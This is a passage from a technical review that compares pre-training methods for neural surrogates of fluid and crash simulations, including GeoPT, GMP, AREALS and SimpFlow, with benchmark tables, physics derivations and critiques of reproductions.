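GMP beat training from scratch in all 12 cases, and the rebuilt GeoPT in 7. The two methods were practically equal on the airliner variants, and GeoPT was clearly better on crashes with 16 or 32 simulations. With 128 simulations, GMP improved on training from scratch by only 1 or 2 percent, so its main advantage over GeoPT at that size was that it didn't make results worse than training from scratch.

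GMP also lowered the error on other networks, in 9 of 12 cases on AB-UPT and in all 12 on GMP-Net, the researchers' own network. These results show that static shapes can help.

The same researchers also tested the parts of GMP separately, on GMP-Net and DrivAerML:

| Pre-training target | 16 cars | 32 cars | 64 cars | 128 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (from scratch) | 0.412 | 0.348 | 0.187 | 0.099 |
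| Inside or outside the object | 0.424 | 0.379 | 0.243 | 0.138 |
| Vector distance | 0.402 | 0.333 | 0.189 | 0.103 |
| Normals and curvature | 0.387 | 0.311 | 0.182 | 0.101 |
| All three GMP targets | 0.346 | 0.299 | 0.178 | 0.097 |

Vector distance alone is the closest match to the GeoPT team's shape-only test. Here it helped a little with few cars and hurt slightly with more. The harm was far smaller than the doubling that Wu and colleagues found, but the two teams agree that this target is not enough. Another static task, predicting whether a point lies inside or outside the object, raised the error by 39 percent with 128 cars.

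Even with good targets, the gain depended on how the three errors were balanced. With 64 cars and a simpler balancing method, GMP reduced Transolver++'s error only from 0.329 to 0.325. With ConFIG, the error fell to 0.302.

### How far to trust the comparison

The comparison of GMP with GeoPT is weaker evidence than GMP's improvement over training from scratch. The Munich and Stuttgart researchers worked without the complete original code, replaced GeoPT's first layer and tested on only 16 cases per task. They also didn't report how much these results varied across repeated runs.

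Their settings for Transolver++ list only three coordinates as input for each point, plus a few numbers that describe the whole simulation. If the rebuilt GeoPT used the same settings in fine-tuning, it never received a velocity at each point, the input that is supposed to let GeoPT use what it learned about motion.

Some results in *Geometry Meets Physics* suggest that chance has a large effect. On Transolver++, GMP's gain on DrivAerML shrinks from 27 percent with 16 cars to 1 percent with 128, as one would expect with more data. But on the complete dataset, which has several times as many cars, the gain rises back to 13 percent (0.104 instead of 0.120). Differences of a few percent between GMP and GeoPT therefore mean little. The increase from 0.180 to 0.218 with 128 cars is larger, but it doesn't match Li and Xiao's results. Their version of GeoPT, which uses the original Transolver and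 keeps the first layer, beat training from scratch in all 24 flow tests, with up to 100 simulations each.

### Ten days against four hours

*Geometry Meets Physics* reports that pre-training took 10 days for GeoPT and 4 hours for GMP on the same hardware, a 60-fold difference. At 12 hours per epoch, 10 days is only about 20 epochs, a tenth of the original number of epochs.

GMP has no fixed dataset, so its epoch is 1,000 newly generated examples. The researchers don't define an epoch for their rebuilt GeoPT. If it means one pass through the shapes, as in the original, each pass took them 17 times as long as it took Wu and colleagues. Their larger network, with 6 layers of 512 channels instead of 8 layers of 256, accounts for a factor of only about three. In that case, their GeoPT would also have had a tenth of the original pre-training, which could explain some of its poor results.

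If an epoch instead covered all 1.3 million stored examples, their run processed 27 million clouds, ten times as many as the original. It would then have processed each cloud six times as fast as the original did, despite using a larger network, which is hard to believe on similar hardware. Neither reading fits well, so the factor of 60 is not a reliable measure of what the two methods need.

The original figures for GeoPT's base model give a ratio of 36 (144 GPU-hours against 4), not counting the work of generating and storing GeoPT's data. Most of the gap in GPU time comes from the amount of training:

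GeoPT: 13,463 shapes × 36,864 points × 200 epochs ≈ 99 billion points

GMP: 1,000 shapes × 3,072 points × 200 epochs ≈ 0.6 billion points

Pre-training with motion doesn't require 160 times as many points. When the GMP researchers doubled the points per shape, pre-training took 9 hours instead of 4, and the error with 64 cars fell only from 0.178 to 0.175. GeoPT might also do well with fewer points per shape and a shorter run, but Wu and colleagues have not published a test of this.

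### Explanations that fit both sets of results

Pre-training on static shapes also worked in a second study, which helps to narrow down the reasons. Chlon and Chlon (2026), in *Large Geometry Models Are Priors for Fast Physics Pretraining*, trained a network to predict the distance to the surface and the direction perpendicular to it, mostly on 3D models with 60 percent of the surface hidden. On DrivAerML, the pre-trained network needed 200 cars to match the accuracy of the same network trained from scratch on 400. A more controlled test used a simplified car body and tuned the training step size separately for each network. In that test, pre-training lowered the error by 22 to 40 percent, depending on the number of simulations. Adding a pre-training target related to curvature brought no further gain.

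Chlon and Chlon give a mathematical reason why distance alone is a weak target. Take a wall with ripples of height H and wavelength λ. In idealised flow below the speed of sound, the pressure along the wall rises and falls by

2 H k / √(1 − M²), with k = 2π/λ

in units of the pressure coefficient, where M is the Mach number. At low speed, ripples 1 millimetre high and 10 centimetres apart give about 0.13. Ripples 0.1 millimetres high and 1 centimetre apart also give 0.13, because the slope is the same. The second wall is ten times closer to being flat, so a network that treats it as flat makes a tenth of the error in distance, but the same error in pressure. Pressure depends on which way the surface faces, and small errors in distance can hide large errors in direction.

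GeoPT's vector distance includes a direction, but the squared error gives it almost no weight near the surface. Suppose a point is 0.01 units from a car door, or one centimetre on a five-metre car. If the network predicts an arrow of the right length in exactly the opposite direction, the squared error is 0.02² = 0.0004. For a point two units away, getting the length wrong by 1 percent produces the same error. If the target is instead a normal of length 1, predicting the opposite direction produces an error of 2² = 4, or 10,000 times more.

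Motion can achieve something similar. A particle that leaves that point near the door at a speed of 1 is 1.01 units from the door after one step if it flies straight out, but only 0.51 if it flies out at 60 degrees to the perpendicular. To predict the second arrow, the network has to combine the velocity with the direction in which the door faces, and a mistake causes an error of half a unit instead of a hundredth. So GeoPT's moving particles and the other teams' normals may both work because they make the surface's direction matter.

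If a particle hits nothing, its arrow after one step is the static arrow at the place where it ends up, and the velocity given to the network determines that place. Much of GeoPT's task therefore depends only on the shape and where the particle ends up, and only contact with the surface adds anything that resembles physics. Testing a version in which particles pass straight through the object would measure how much the contact contributes, but Wu and colleagues did not include one in their published tests.

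Having to use information from other points could itself help. A network that can compute the target at each point from that point's own inputs doesn't have to pass information between points, which a flow simulation requires. That would explain why the static arrow failed, if the network already had the distance and direction. It would also explain why Li and Xiao's simple geometric rule failed on DrivAerML, since the rule uses a flow direction but needs only local inputs. Similarly, Chlon and Chlon found that a network that had learned only local properties of the surface got the normals right to within 1.6 degrees, but did worse after transfer than a network trained from scratch, for every number of cars tested.

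How the network is handled between the two rounds of training also affects the results. The Munich and Stuttgart researchers credit part of GMP's success to starting fine-tuning with most of the network fixed. Chlon and Chlon found that resetting the part of their network that produces the predictions raised the error on DrivAerML from 0.240 to 0.271. Wu and colleagues don't describe any such precaution for their shape-only network, so fine-tuning may have caused some of the damage on DrivAerML.

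None of this shows that the motion is unnecessary. On AirCraft, GeoPT lost nearly all its benefit with only six motions per shape, and on crashes with 32 simulations, even the rebuilt version was far ahead of GMP. Speed, direction or impact varies in these tasks, and a static target cannot prepare a network for a velocity input. To separate the effects of motion and shape, someone would have to pre-train the original Transolver on the same ShapeNet models with the same inputs, once with moving particles and once with static arrows and normals.

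## Does the training task teach physics?

According to MIT News, GeoPT's sticking particles give models "a sense of how physics works". Wu and colleagues are more exact in an appendix to their paper, where they write that the particles obey a transport equation that conserves mass, and that a network trained on them therefore learns a law that air and water also obey. The equation is correct, but it leaves out most of what makes air press on a car, and the network never has to predict the conserved quantity.

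### The transport equation

Wu and colleagues describe a very large crowd of particles by its density f(x, v, t), which is the number of particles near position x that have a velocity near v at time t. A particle in free flight that is at x now was at x − vΔt a short time Δt ago, with the same velocity. The density therefore moves along with the particles:

f(x, v, t + Δt) = f(x − vΔt, v, t)

For a very short Δt, the left side is f + Δt ∂f/∂t and the right side is f − Δt v · ∇f, where ∇f measures how f changes from place to place. Subtracting f from both sides and dividing by Δt gives the collisionless transport equation:

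∂f/∂t + v · ∇f = 0

At the object's surface, particles leave the air and join those already stuck there. Let n be an arrow of length 1 that points into the object. During Δt, a patch of surface collects the approaching particles that are no further away than (v · n)Δt. The density of stuck particles, f_G, therefore grows at the rate

∂f_G/∂t = (v · n)₊ f

where the plus sign means that particles flying away from the surface count as zero. The air loses exactly as many particles as the surface gains, so the total stays the same.

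Suppose 1,000 particles are spread evenly over the two units in front of a wall, fly towards it at 0.5 units per step, and stick when they reach it. There are 500 particles per unit, so 250 reach the wall in each step. After one step 750 are flying and 250 are stuck, and after two steps there are 500 of each.

This is real physics for a gas so thin that its molecules hardly ever meet, such as the air around a satellite in low orbit. At sea level, an air molecule travels only about 70 nanometres between collisions. Wu and colleagues note that the Boltzmann equation for ordinary gases adds a term for collisions, and that the Navier–Stokes equations add momentum. They argue that motion along paths and contact with a boundary occur in all these systems. They therefore expect learning both to help a network after fine-tuning, but don't claim that this guarantees success on every kind of problem.

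### What the particles leave out

Collisions are what allow air to push. When air at 140 kilometres an hour comes to rest against the nose of a car, the pressure there rises by

½ρv² ≈ ½ × 1.2 × 39² ≈ 910 pascals

where ρ is the air's density in kilograms per cubic metre and v its speed in metres per second. The high pressure slows the air that is still on its way and turns it aside, so most of it flows over the bonnet or around the sides without touching the nose. A GeoPT particle on the same course flies straight into the car. On contact it loses all its momentum, and neither the car nor the neighbouring particles receive any of it.

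Conservation of mass also constrains these particles less than it constrains air. In a steady flow, air cannot pile up anywhere, so it has to speed up where the gap between the car and the road narrows. Its speed at one point therefore depends on its speed at others. GeoPT's particles pile up on the surface, and each keeps its randomly drawn velocity until it gets there, so conserving their number doesn't constrain how one particle's velocity relates to another's.

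Straight flight is a better approximation at several times the speed of sound, because pressure cannot travel far enough upstream to deflect the oncoming air before it gets close to the object. Isaac Newton pictured a fluid as particles that fly straight until they hit something, and engineers still use a formula based on this idea to estimate pressure quickly at such speeds. But the formula depends on the momentum that the particles deliver to the surface, while GeoPT's targets contain only distances and directions.

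### Learning a law by squared error

Wu and colleagues write that pre-training will "enforce the model output maintain the mass conservation law", reasoning that the network in effect estimates the density f. But the network actually predicts three arrows for each particle. Given 36,864 particles, it returns 36,864 sets of arrows, even with random weights. Its predictions cannot create or destroy particles, so it has nothing to learn about their number. It can learn where the particles go, but minimizing the squared error only makes its mistakes small on average.

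A neural simulator that predicts a flow has to respect conservation, and a small average error doesn't guarantee that it will. In *Prediction Is Not Physics*, Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026) trained a network to continue the motion of a pendulum, whose energy should stay constant. The mean squared error was only 0.00034, yet the energy fluctuated 36,000 times as much as in the true motion. That ratio exaggerates the problem, because the true energy is constant almost to the last digit. The fluctuation, 0.023, is less than 0.2 percent of the range of energies in the training data. Still, the energy drifted even though the researchers nudged the prediction back towards a constant value after every step.

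Designers can build strict conservation into a network. *An Exterior-Embedding Neural Operator Framework for Preserving Conservation Laws* (Gao, 2025) adds two parts to an existing network. One extracts the conserved quantity from the input, and the other adjusts the prediction to match that amount. In the simplest case, if the predicted water in 200 equal cells totals 98 litres instead of 100, adding 0.01 litres to each cell restores the total.

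GeoPT has no such step, so any conservation in its final predictions must come from learning to match the solver's results during fine-tuning. The published tests don't check whether as much air leaves a region as enters it.

### An identity about the starting moment

The paper's other theoretical argument is that shape-only pre-training learns only an average of GeoPT's task. For two networks that each perform their own task perfectly, Wu and colleagues write this as

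slice( E_V[ F_GeoPT(x; G, V) ] ) = F_shape(x; G)

where E_V is the average over velocities and "slice" means keeping only the moment t = 0.

No particle has moved at t = 0, so the identity would hold even if the particles flew in spirals or passed through walls. It therefore can't be used to determine which kinds of motion are useful.

Averaging loses information at the later moments. For a particle 1.5 units from a large flat wall, the distance from the wall after two steps can be anything from 0 to 5.5, depending on the particle's velocity, and the average is about 1.7. Shape-only pre-training doesn't teach the model even this average, since its only target is the starting distance of 1.5.

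### Patterns inside the network

The pictures of Transolver's tokens provide some evidence. The tokens separated the air in front of a car from the air behind it after training on solver data, but not after shape-only training. Wu and colleagues made similar pictures for the pre-trained GeoPT network, before training it on any solver data, and varied the velocity condition.

The patterns tilted in a crosswind and became more concentrated at higher wind speeds. The same happened around the airliner when the team changed the angle of attack and the speed. In the car pictures, the differences were clearer in the last layer than in the fourth, which the team attributes to Transolver's design.

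The straight paths in GeoPT's training can explain the tilt even if the network has learned nothing about airflow. If all velocities point from the nose of the car to its tail, particles in front approach the car and particles behind it move away. The network has to tell the two groups apart to predict their arrows, and when the velocities turn, the region from which particles hit the car turns too. This usefully resembles a real flow, where upstream and downstream also differ. But the disturbed air behind a car contains eddies and flows partly back towards the car, which straight paths can't represent. The paths are also short. At the car setting of 0.3 units per step, two steps cover 0.6 units, so only particles within about 60 centimetres of a five-metre car can reach it.

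Pictures of selected tokens can't show how much of the solver's flow the network already represents. A better test would be to freeze the pre-trained network, measure how well a simple formula can compute the solver's pressure from its channels, and repeat this with a shape-only network and a random one for comparison. Feeding GeoPT's features into a new network helped, but that result doesn't show what the features contain.

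### Deriving the targets from the flow equation

Chlon and Chlon object to the principle behind GeoPT's approach. In a table comparing it with their own method, AREALS, they write that GeoPT's synthetic dynamics "obey no conservation law". AREALS trains a 3.2-million-parameter network on static properties of shapes, without moving particles. Chlon and Chlon chose these properties by working out which information about a shape a flow equation depends on.

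They start from an idealised flow without friction or eddies, which follows the surface everywhere. The velocity in such a flow is the gradient of a single function φ, the potential. At low speed, conservation of mass then becomes

∇ · ∇φ = 0

with the condition that no air passes through the surface. Now suppose that a designer changes the car slightly. Instead of solving this equation around the new car, we can stretch the space around it until the new surface coincides with the old one. The equation becomes

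∇ · (A ∇φ) = 0

where the matrix A describes the stretching at each point. The surface is now the same as before, and the whole effect of the new shape is in A.

Chlon and Chlon show that an error ε in the position of the surface and an error δ in its direction change A by at most a constant times

ε/ℓ + δ

where ℓ is the distance from the surface within which every point has only one nearest surface point. Curvature matters only for how A varies from place to place. They therefore train the network on the distance to the surface and on the normal line, which is perpendicular to the surface but doesn't distinguish inside from outside. This lets them use 61,822 3D models from the web without repairing gaps or reversed surfaces.

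These targets are closely related to GeoPT's. Half the squared distance to the surface, η = d²/2, has gradient x − p at a point x, where p is the nearest surface point. This gradient is GeoPT's static arrow with the sign reversed. The second derivatives of η at the surface give the normal line.

To test this reasoning, Chlon and Chlon added ripples to a simple car shape in 30 different ways and computed the idealised flow for each. The change in pressure per unit of shape change rose from 1.8 to 24 as the ripples became shorter when they measured shape change by position alone. This ratio stayed between 0.45 and 0.57 when they also included the normal lines. A network that reproduces both position and normal lines well therefore has the information it needs for this kind of flow. They acknowledge that the calculation doesn't cover the turbulent air behind a real car.

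### Results with AREALS

On real benchmarks, AREALS needed much less data than the same network trained from scratch. To reach a set accuracy on WindsorML, a collection of simplified car bodies, it needed 35 simulations instead of 137. On DrivAerNet++, a larger collection of cars, it needed 1,623 instead of 3,246. These savings are rough estimates, because each amount of data tested was about twice the previous one. Many of the DrivAerNet++ runs were also still improving when they ended. With longer training on all 6,492 cars, pre-training lowered the error by only 2 percent.

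Chlon and Chlon's results with the matrix A make it doubtful that the derivation explains the success. A contains everything that the idealised flow equation takes from a change of shape, yet their network limited to local properties of the surface was unsuccessful even though it had learned to predict A with an error of only 1.9 percent. When they added A to the targets of AREALS, the results hardly changed. Their explanation is that A is useful only together with the distance field of the whole object, which the local network never learned.

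That may be right, but distance and normals could also be good targets for simpler reasons. A month earlier, *Geometry Meets Physics* reported gains from similar targets.

Chlon and Chlon also measured attention inside their network on 16 aircraft wings. After pre-training, the part that makes the predictions put 52 percent of its attention on surface within a quarter of the wing's average radius, compared with 3 percent if attention were spread evenly over the surface. Fine-tuning on simulations then raised the share beyond half the radius from 17 to 40 percent. The pressure at one point of a wing depends on the shape of the whole wing, and the network evidently learned much of this long-range dependence from the simulations.

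Chlon and Chlon did not compare AREALS with GeoPT directly. In their main tests, the network receives pressure readings from a few sensors but not the wind direction, whereas GeoPT needs the wind as an input. They add that rebuilding GeoPT's task inside their own network would not be a fair test of the published model. But the wind is fixed in their car tests without sensors, so they could have fine-tuned the public GeoPT networks for those tests.

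### Which conservation law

GeoPT's dynamics conserve the number of particles, so the statement that they obey no conservation law is literally false. They do not conserve momentum or energy, however, because a particle loses both when it sticks. The objection also applies to AREALS, since the distance to a car door is not conserved either. Both teams' derivations include conservation of mass, but neither network's predictions have to satisfy it.

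Chlon and Chlon's derivation identifies the properties of a shape that matter to one idealised flow, but it doesn't cover how air moves when the wind changes. Wu and colleagues' derivation identifies a feature that many physical systems share, which is that things travel and meet surfaces. It gives no reason to expect that learning this feature will reduce the number of simulations needed by 20 percent, or by 60, so the support for GeoPT has to come from experiments.

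### What "learns physics" can mean

GeoPT learns physics if learning physics means needing fewer simulations. In Li and Xiao's small reproduction, shape-only pre-training did worse than training from scratch in 11 of 20 cases, while GeoPT did worse in only one. A physicist would also require that the network can apply a law to new questions.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) devised a test of whether a model learns physics from its training task. They trained a transformer on the orbits of planets until it predicted them accurately, then fine-tuned it on a small set of gravitational forces. If it had learned Newton's mechanics, a few examples should have been enough for it to predict the forces correctly. Instead, the forces it predicted followed a nonsensical law that differed between parts of the data.

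Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the network's design, which treated each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols with no indication of which were neighbours. Using plain numbers and adding noise to the training inputs fixed this, and the network then fitted ellipses to the orbits. It represented forces only when the researchers also limited its memory to the most recent positions. A network can therefore make accurate predictions by learning either the law or the shape of the curve.

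GeoPT works with plain coordinates and receives only each particle's current position and velocity, so it may well learn the law behind its pre-training data, which is that particles travel in a straight line until they hit a surface. Pre-training doesn't include pressure, so the network can learn about it only from the solver's data.

A similar test for GeoPT would fine-tune it on ships sailing straight ahead, then test its predictions of the flow around ships sailing at an angle. The published ship tests use the same range of angles for training and testing, so a network can do well by interpolating between examples. With only one direction in the fine-tuning data, GeoPT would have to rely on what it learned about direction in pre-training.

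## Pre-training on simplified or existing flow simulations

GeoPT's pre-training leaves out pressure. In November 2026, Li and Xiao, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, tried adding it. Their method, SimpFlow, pre-trains Transolver on crude calculations of the flow around ShapeNet shapes, which take even less computing than GeoPT's particle calculations. Other groups pre-train on existing accurate simulations, or combine accurate simulations with ones that take less computing.

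### Potential flow from source panels

SimpFlow computes potential flow, an idealised flow without friction or eddies, which Chlon and Chlon also start from. Far from the object, the velocity equals the undisturbed wind a, an arrow of length 1, so all velocities are expressed as multiples of the wind speed.

Most flow solvers need a mesh that fills the air, but the source-panel method, which dates from the 1960s, needs only the surface. The program first reduces each closed 3D model to about 4,000 triangles, or panels. It treats panel j as a source that emits air evenly with an unknown strength σ_j (a negative strength absorbs air). The velocity at a point x is the wind plus the contributions of all panels:

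v(x) = a + Σ_j σ_j K_j(x)

K_j(x) is the velocity that panel j would cause at x if its strength were 1. Away from the panel, it weakens with the square of the distance. The program chooses the strengths so that no air crosses the centre of any panel:

n_i · v(c_i) = 0 for every panel i

where c_i is the panel's centre and n_i an arrow perpendicular to it. For 4,000 panels, this gives 4,000 linear equations with 4,000 unknowns. Each strength depends on all the others, so the computed velocity at a car's windscreen depends on the bonnet and the tail as well.

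Bernoulli's equation then gives the pressure. In this idealised flow, p + ½ρ‖u‖² has the same value everywhere, where u is the velocity in metres per second, so the pressure falls wherever the air speeds up. In terms of the pressure coefficient C_p, which is the pressure relative to the undisturbed air divided by ½ρ times the wind speed squared,

C_p = 1 − ‖v‖²

C_p is 1 where the air comes to rest, 0 where it moves at the wind speed, and negative where it moves faster.

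Because the equations for the strengths are linear, solutions for different winds can simply be added. The program solves them for three winds, one along each axis, and stores the resulting velocities b₁, b₂ and b₃ at every point. For any other wind direction,

v = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃

Suppose that at some point a wind along the first axis produces the velocity (1.2, 0.1, 0) and a wind along the second produces (0.2, 0.9, 0). For the wind (0.8, 0.6, 0), the velocity is

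0.8 × (1.2, 0.1, 0) + 0.6 × (0.2, 0.9, 0) = (1.08, 0.62, 0)

and C_p is 1 − (1.08² + 0.62²) ≈ −0.55. The pressure has to come last because it depends on the square of the velocity. Adding the two separate pressures with the same weights would give −0.27, about half the correct suction.

### What potential flow captures and omits

A sphere shows both the strength and the weakness of the method. Potential flow around it has an exact solution,

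C_p = 1 − (9/4) sin²θ

where θ is the angle from the front. At the front, the air stops and C_p is 1. Around the widest part, the air moves at 1.5 times the wind speed and C_p is −1.25. A real car has the same pattern of high pressure at the nose and suction over the roof. But at the back of the sphere the formula gives 1 again, so the pressure there pushes forward exactly as hard as the pressure at the front pushes back, and the sphere has no drag. Real air breaks away from the rear and leaves a wake. Potential flow has no wake, and it also omits friction, turbulence, the compression of air at high speed and the waves that a ship makes.

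SimpFlow's pressures are very poor predictions. Their relative L2 error is 1.41 on the surfaces of the DrivAerML test cars, whereas assuming undisturbed pressure everywhere would give an error of exactly 1. The error is 1.46 on the NASA-CRM airliner and 4.05 on AirCraft, whose designs fly at several times the speed of sound. Using more panels doesn't help much, since most of the error comes from the missing physics. On the airliner, the error rises from 1.29 with 2,000 panels to 1.62 with 8,000.

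The number of panels also matters little for pre-training once there are enough of them. With 20 labelled simulations per task, networks pre-trained with 500 panels did worse than those pre-trained with 1,000, but increasing the number from 2,000 to 8,000 did not consistently improve results.

### GeoPT and SimpFlow on equal data

For a fair comparison, Li and Xiao retrained GeoPT on SimpFlow's 8,971 shapes, with 40 examples per shape and 12,288 points per example. This gave about as many point clouds as in the original GeoPT run, each with a third as many points. Fine-tuning was also smaller, with 4,096 fixed points per simulation for most tasks instead of the full mesh. The tasks were to predict surface pressure on cars and both kinds of aircraft, water velocity around ships, and pressure and velocity in the air around cars. Each task was tested with four or five amounts of data, for a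 total of 24 tests. The table gives the relative L2 error for the smallest and largest amounts. The "local rule" is a control without a real flow calculation.

| Task | Simulations | From scratch | Local rule | GeoPT, retrained | SimpFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirCraft | 20 | 0.225 | 0.217 | 0.206 | 0.184 |
| | 100 | 0.159 | 0.150 | 0.134 | 0.147 |
| NASA-CRM | 20 | 0.392 | 0.311 | 0.278 | 0.221 |
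| | 100 | 0.126 | 0.130 | 0.104 | 0.105 |
| DrivAerML, surface | 20 | 0.286 | 0.302 | 0.221 | 0.213 |
| | 100 | 0.159 | 0.184 | 0.130 | 0.128 |
| DTCHull | 20 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.063 | 0.057 |
| | 100 | 0.054 | 0.053 | 0.048 | 0.046 |
| DrivAerML, air | 10 | 0.117 | 0.118 | 0.093 | 0.086 |
| | 40 | 0.071 | 0.074 | 0.062 | 0.059 |

The retrained GeoPT beat training from scratch in all 24 tests. This is the best independent support for the method so far, because it comes from a rival team that generated its own particle data. The savings in labelled simulations are also close to those in the original experiments. In the table below, both sets of GeoPT figures come from linear interpolation between the measured errors.

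| Task | GeoPT, original | GeoPT, retrained | SimpFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| AirCraft | 45% | 43% | 48% |
| NASA-CRM | 26% | 24% | 35% |
| DrivAerML (surface in the retrained tests) | 42% | 41% | 48% |
| DTCHull | 61% | 46% | 68% |

SimpFlow had a lower error than GeoPT in 21 of the 24 tests, but mostly by a small margin. On average, GeoPT's error was 18 percent below that of training from scratch, and SimpFlow's was another 5 percent below GeoPT's. SimpFlow predicts pressure and velocity in both rounds of training, so it can keep its last layer, while GeoPT needs a new one. This advantage doesn't explain SimpFlow's lead, because it still had the lower error in 21 of the 24 tests when Li and Xiao gave it a new last layer too.

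GeoPT won on AirCraft with 80 and 100 simulations and on the airliner with 100. The only clear win was on AirCraft with 100, where its error was 0.134 against 0.147. In SimpFlow's pre-training, the network receives the flight speed as an input, but the pressure coefficients it has to predict don't depend on speed, so it learns not to use that input. GeoPT's targets do depend on speed, which may help on aircraft once there are enough simulations to make use of it.

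Li and Xiao ran each experiment with only one random seed, so they cannot tell how much the errors vary by chance. Some test sets are also small. The one for ships has 10 ships, and the one for the air around cars has 7 cars. How often SimpFlow beats GeoPT also depends on the number of panels. Of the 22 tests that Li and Xiao ran at all three resolutions, SimpFlow won 15 with 2,000 panels and 19 with either 4,000 or 8,000.

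The crash results are mixed for both methods:

| Crash simulations | From scratch | GeoPT, retrained | SimpFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.551 | 0.532 | 0.479 |
| 40 | 0.315 | 0.330 | 0.384 |
| 60 | 0.172 | 0.178 | 0.185 |
| 80 | 0.124 | 0.123 | 0.123 |

Pre-training on airflow is, unsurprisingly, poor preparation for predicting how metal crumples. The GeoPT column is more worrying, because Wu and colleagues found an improvement on crashes with every amount of data they tested. The reduced scale or the single seed could explain the difference, but for now their crash result lacks independent support.

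### Labelling time

SimpFlow took 0.111 seconds per training example on four threads of a server processor, compared with 0.309 for GeoPT. SimpFlow spent most of that time solving the equations for the panels. Combining the stored solutions for a new wind took almost no time, whereas GeoPT has to trace the particles again for every new set of velocities.

The measurement somewhat favours SimpFlow. It used four point clouds per shape and ten winds per cloud, as Li and Xiao did when generating the data for aircraft and ships. For cars, the wind always comes from straight ahead and each example has a new point cloud, so stored solutions for other winds are of no use. The published timings suggest that SimpFlow then takes up to 0.35 seconds per car example, compared with 0.54 for GeoPT on the same car.

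Either way, the difference in labelling time hardly matters to a user. At the measured averages, labelling all 358,840 examples takes 11 hours with SimpFlow and 31 with GeoPT, and pre-training SimpFlow takes another 25 GPU-hours. A more realistic flow calculation would make labelling slow enough to matter. Li and Xiao estimate that labelling takes 135.5 seconds per example on an A100 in a concurrent project by Shen, Liu and Wang, who pre-train on coarse lattice-Boltzmann simulations.

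### A control with only local geometry

To find out whether the flow calculation matters, Li and Xiao replaced it with a rule that uses only the nearest point on the surface:

v = a − ω(a · η)η, with ω = exp(−(d/0.5)²)

Here d is the distance to the surface and η is the direction to it. Near the surface, the rule removes the part of the wind blowing straight at the surface and keeps the part running along it. Far away, the rule leaves the wind unchanged. Bernoulli's equation again gives the pressure.

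The local rule can slow the air but never speed it up, so it produces no suction. At the widest part of a sphere, it gives a pressure coefficient of 0 instead of −1.25. Pre-training on this rule gave worse results than training from scratch in all nine tests on DrivAerML. SimpFlow's error was 20.7 percent lower than the local rule's on average across all 24 tests.

AirCraft is an exception, as pre-training on the local rule beat training from scratch with every amount of data. The rule makes the pressure at the surface proportional to (a · n)², where n is perpendicular to the surface. Newton's formula for very fast flow depends on angle in the same way for surfaces that face the wind. Over the front 85 percent of the aircraft, the rule's pressures had an error of 0.55, compared with 2.13 for potential flow. Yet SimpFlow still gave a better final network than the rule did in all five AirCraft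 tests. Accurate pre-training targets evidently matter less than targets that make the network relate distant parts of a shape to each other.

### Pooling existing simulations

A network can also pre-train on accurate simulations that other people have already run. In *Cross-Domain Pretraining for Steady-State Neural CFD Surrogates*, Anthony Zhou, Barati Farimani and colleagues (2026) combined six datasets of cars and wings, about 70,000 simulations in total. To make the datasets compatible, they turned all the objects to face the same way and converted pressures, friction and velocities to dimensionless numbers such as C_p. They then fine-tuned the network on datasets it had not trained on, using only a few simulations from each. The table shows the average error with eight simulations.

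| New dataset | From scratch | Pre-trained on the best single dataset | Pre-trained on all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified car (AhmedML) | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Submarine | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Combat drone | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Airliner with flaps extended | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

Pooling the datasets was only slightly better than choosing the best single one, but a user can't know in advance which one that is. These fine-tuning runs lasted 400 training steps, which is very few for a network that starts from random weights. With 4,000 steps, the pre-trained network needed 4 to 8 simulations to match a network trained from scratch on 64, or 88 to 94 percent fewer. That is far more than GeoPT's reduction of 20 to 60 percent, although the two studies used different networks, tasks and amounts of data, and neither tested the other's method.

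Without fine-tuning, the pooled network performed poorly, with errors from 0.31 on the simplified car to 0.90 on the airliner. The main results also rely on the average and spread of each new dataset's fields, which someone with only eight simulations would have to estimate. Zhou and colleagues repeated the tests with fixed scales for all datasets, and the errors after fine-tuning barely changed.

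Users can pre-train this way without running any simulations if the data are public, but producing the data took a great deal of computation. DrivAerML alone took about 31 million core-hours and supplied less than 1% of the pooled simulations. Some of the data also have restrictive licences. DrivAerNet++, the largest car dataset in the pool, is not free for commercial use.

### From one vehicle dataset to another

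Two other studies of existing simulations had less uniform results. In *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics*, Nerrise, Busch and colleagues (2026) took five kinds of network pre-trained on 436 DrivAerML cars and fine-tuned them on ten simulations from each of four other vehicle datasets. Fine-tuning beat training from scratch in only 17 of 40 comparisons, with surface pressure and friction counted separately. Pre-training helped about as rarely on the SUVs in one dataset as on simplified car bodies, even though the SUVs resemble the DrivAerML cars much more.

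This seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues, who found that pre-training on any single dataset was better than none. The baselines probably account for much of the difference. Nerrise and colleagues trained every network until its error stopped falling and used a larger step size for those starting from scratch, which made for a much stronger baseline than 400 steps would. The two teams also prepared the data differently. Nerrise and colleagues left one dataset in its original coordinates, where a different axis points upwards, so the pre-trained network received those cars lying on their sides.

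The effect of pre-training also depends on the amount of new data. In a separate test on AhmedML with the AB-UPT network, pre-training lowered the pressure error by 26 percent with one new simulation and by 8 percent with four, but raised it by 37 percent with ten.

In *Transfer Learning and Experience Replay for Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates*, Raut, Bor and colleagues (2026) at the simulation company Luminary had more success with pre-training shapes closer to those used in fine-tuning. They pre-trained on 1,981 SUVs and fine-tuned on pickup trucks. With 100 trucks, the network was at least as accurate as one trained from scratch on 200. But the network trained from scratch used a fifth of the step size used in fine-tuning, and it might have done better with a larger one. Nerrise and colleagues had made the reverse choice, with a smaller step size in fine-tuning.

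In a version that predicted only the surface, fine-tuning on 100 trucks lowered the errors in pressure and friction but raised the error in drag by 8.4 percent. Fine-tuning on more trucks lowered the drag error as well.

Fine-tuning also makes a network less accurate on the data it was first trained on. After fine-tuning on ten simulations from DrivAerNet++, Transolver's pressure error on the original DrivAerML cars rose from 0.042 to 0.350. Nerrise and colleagues reduced this to 0.096, without losing accuracy on the new cars, by continuing to train on some of the old simulations. Their method, GeoReplay, prioritises old cars that resemble the new ones and uses an old example only when it would change the weights in a similar direction to the new data. GeoPT users can avoid the problem by keeping a separate fine-tuned copy for each task, unless they need one network for all their cars.

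### Mixing cheap and accurate simulations

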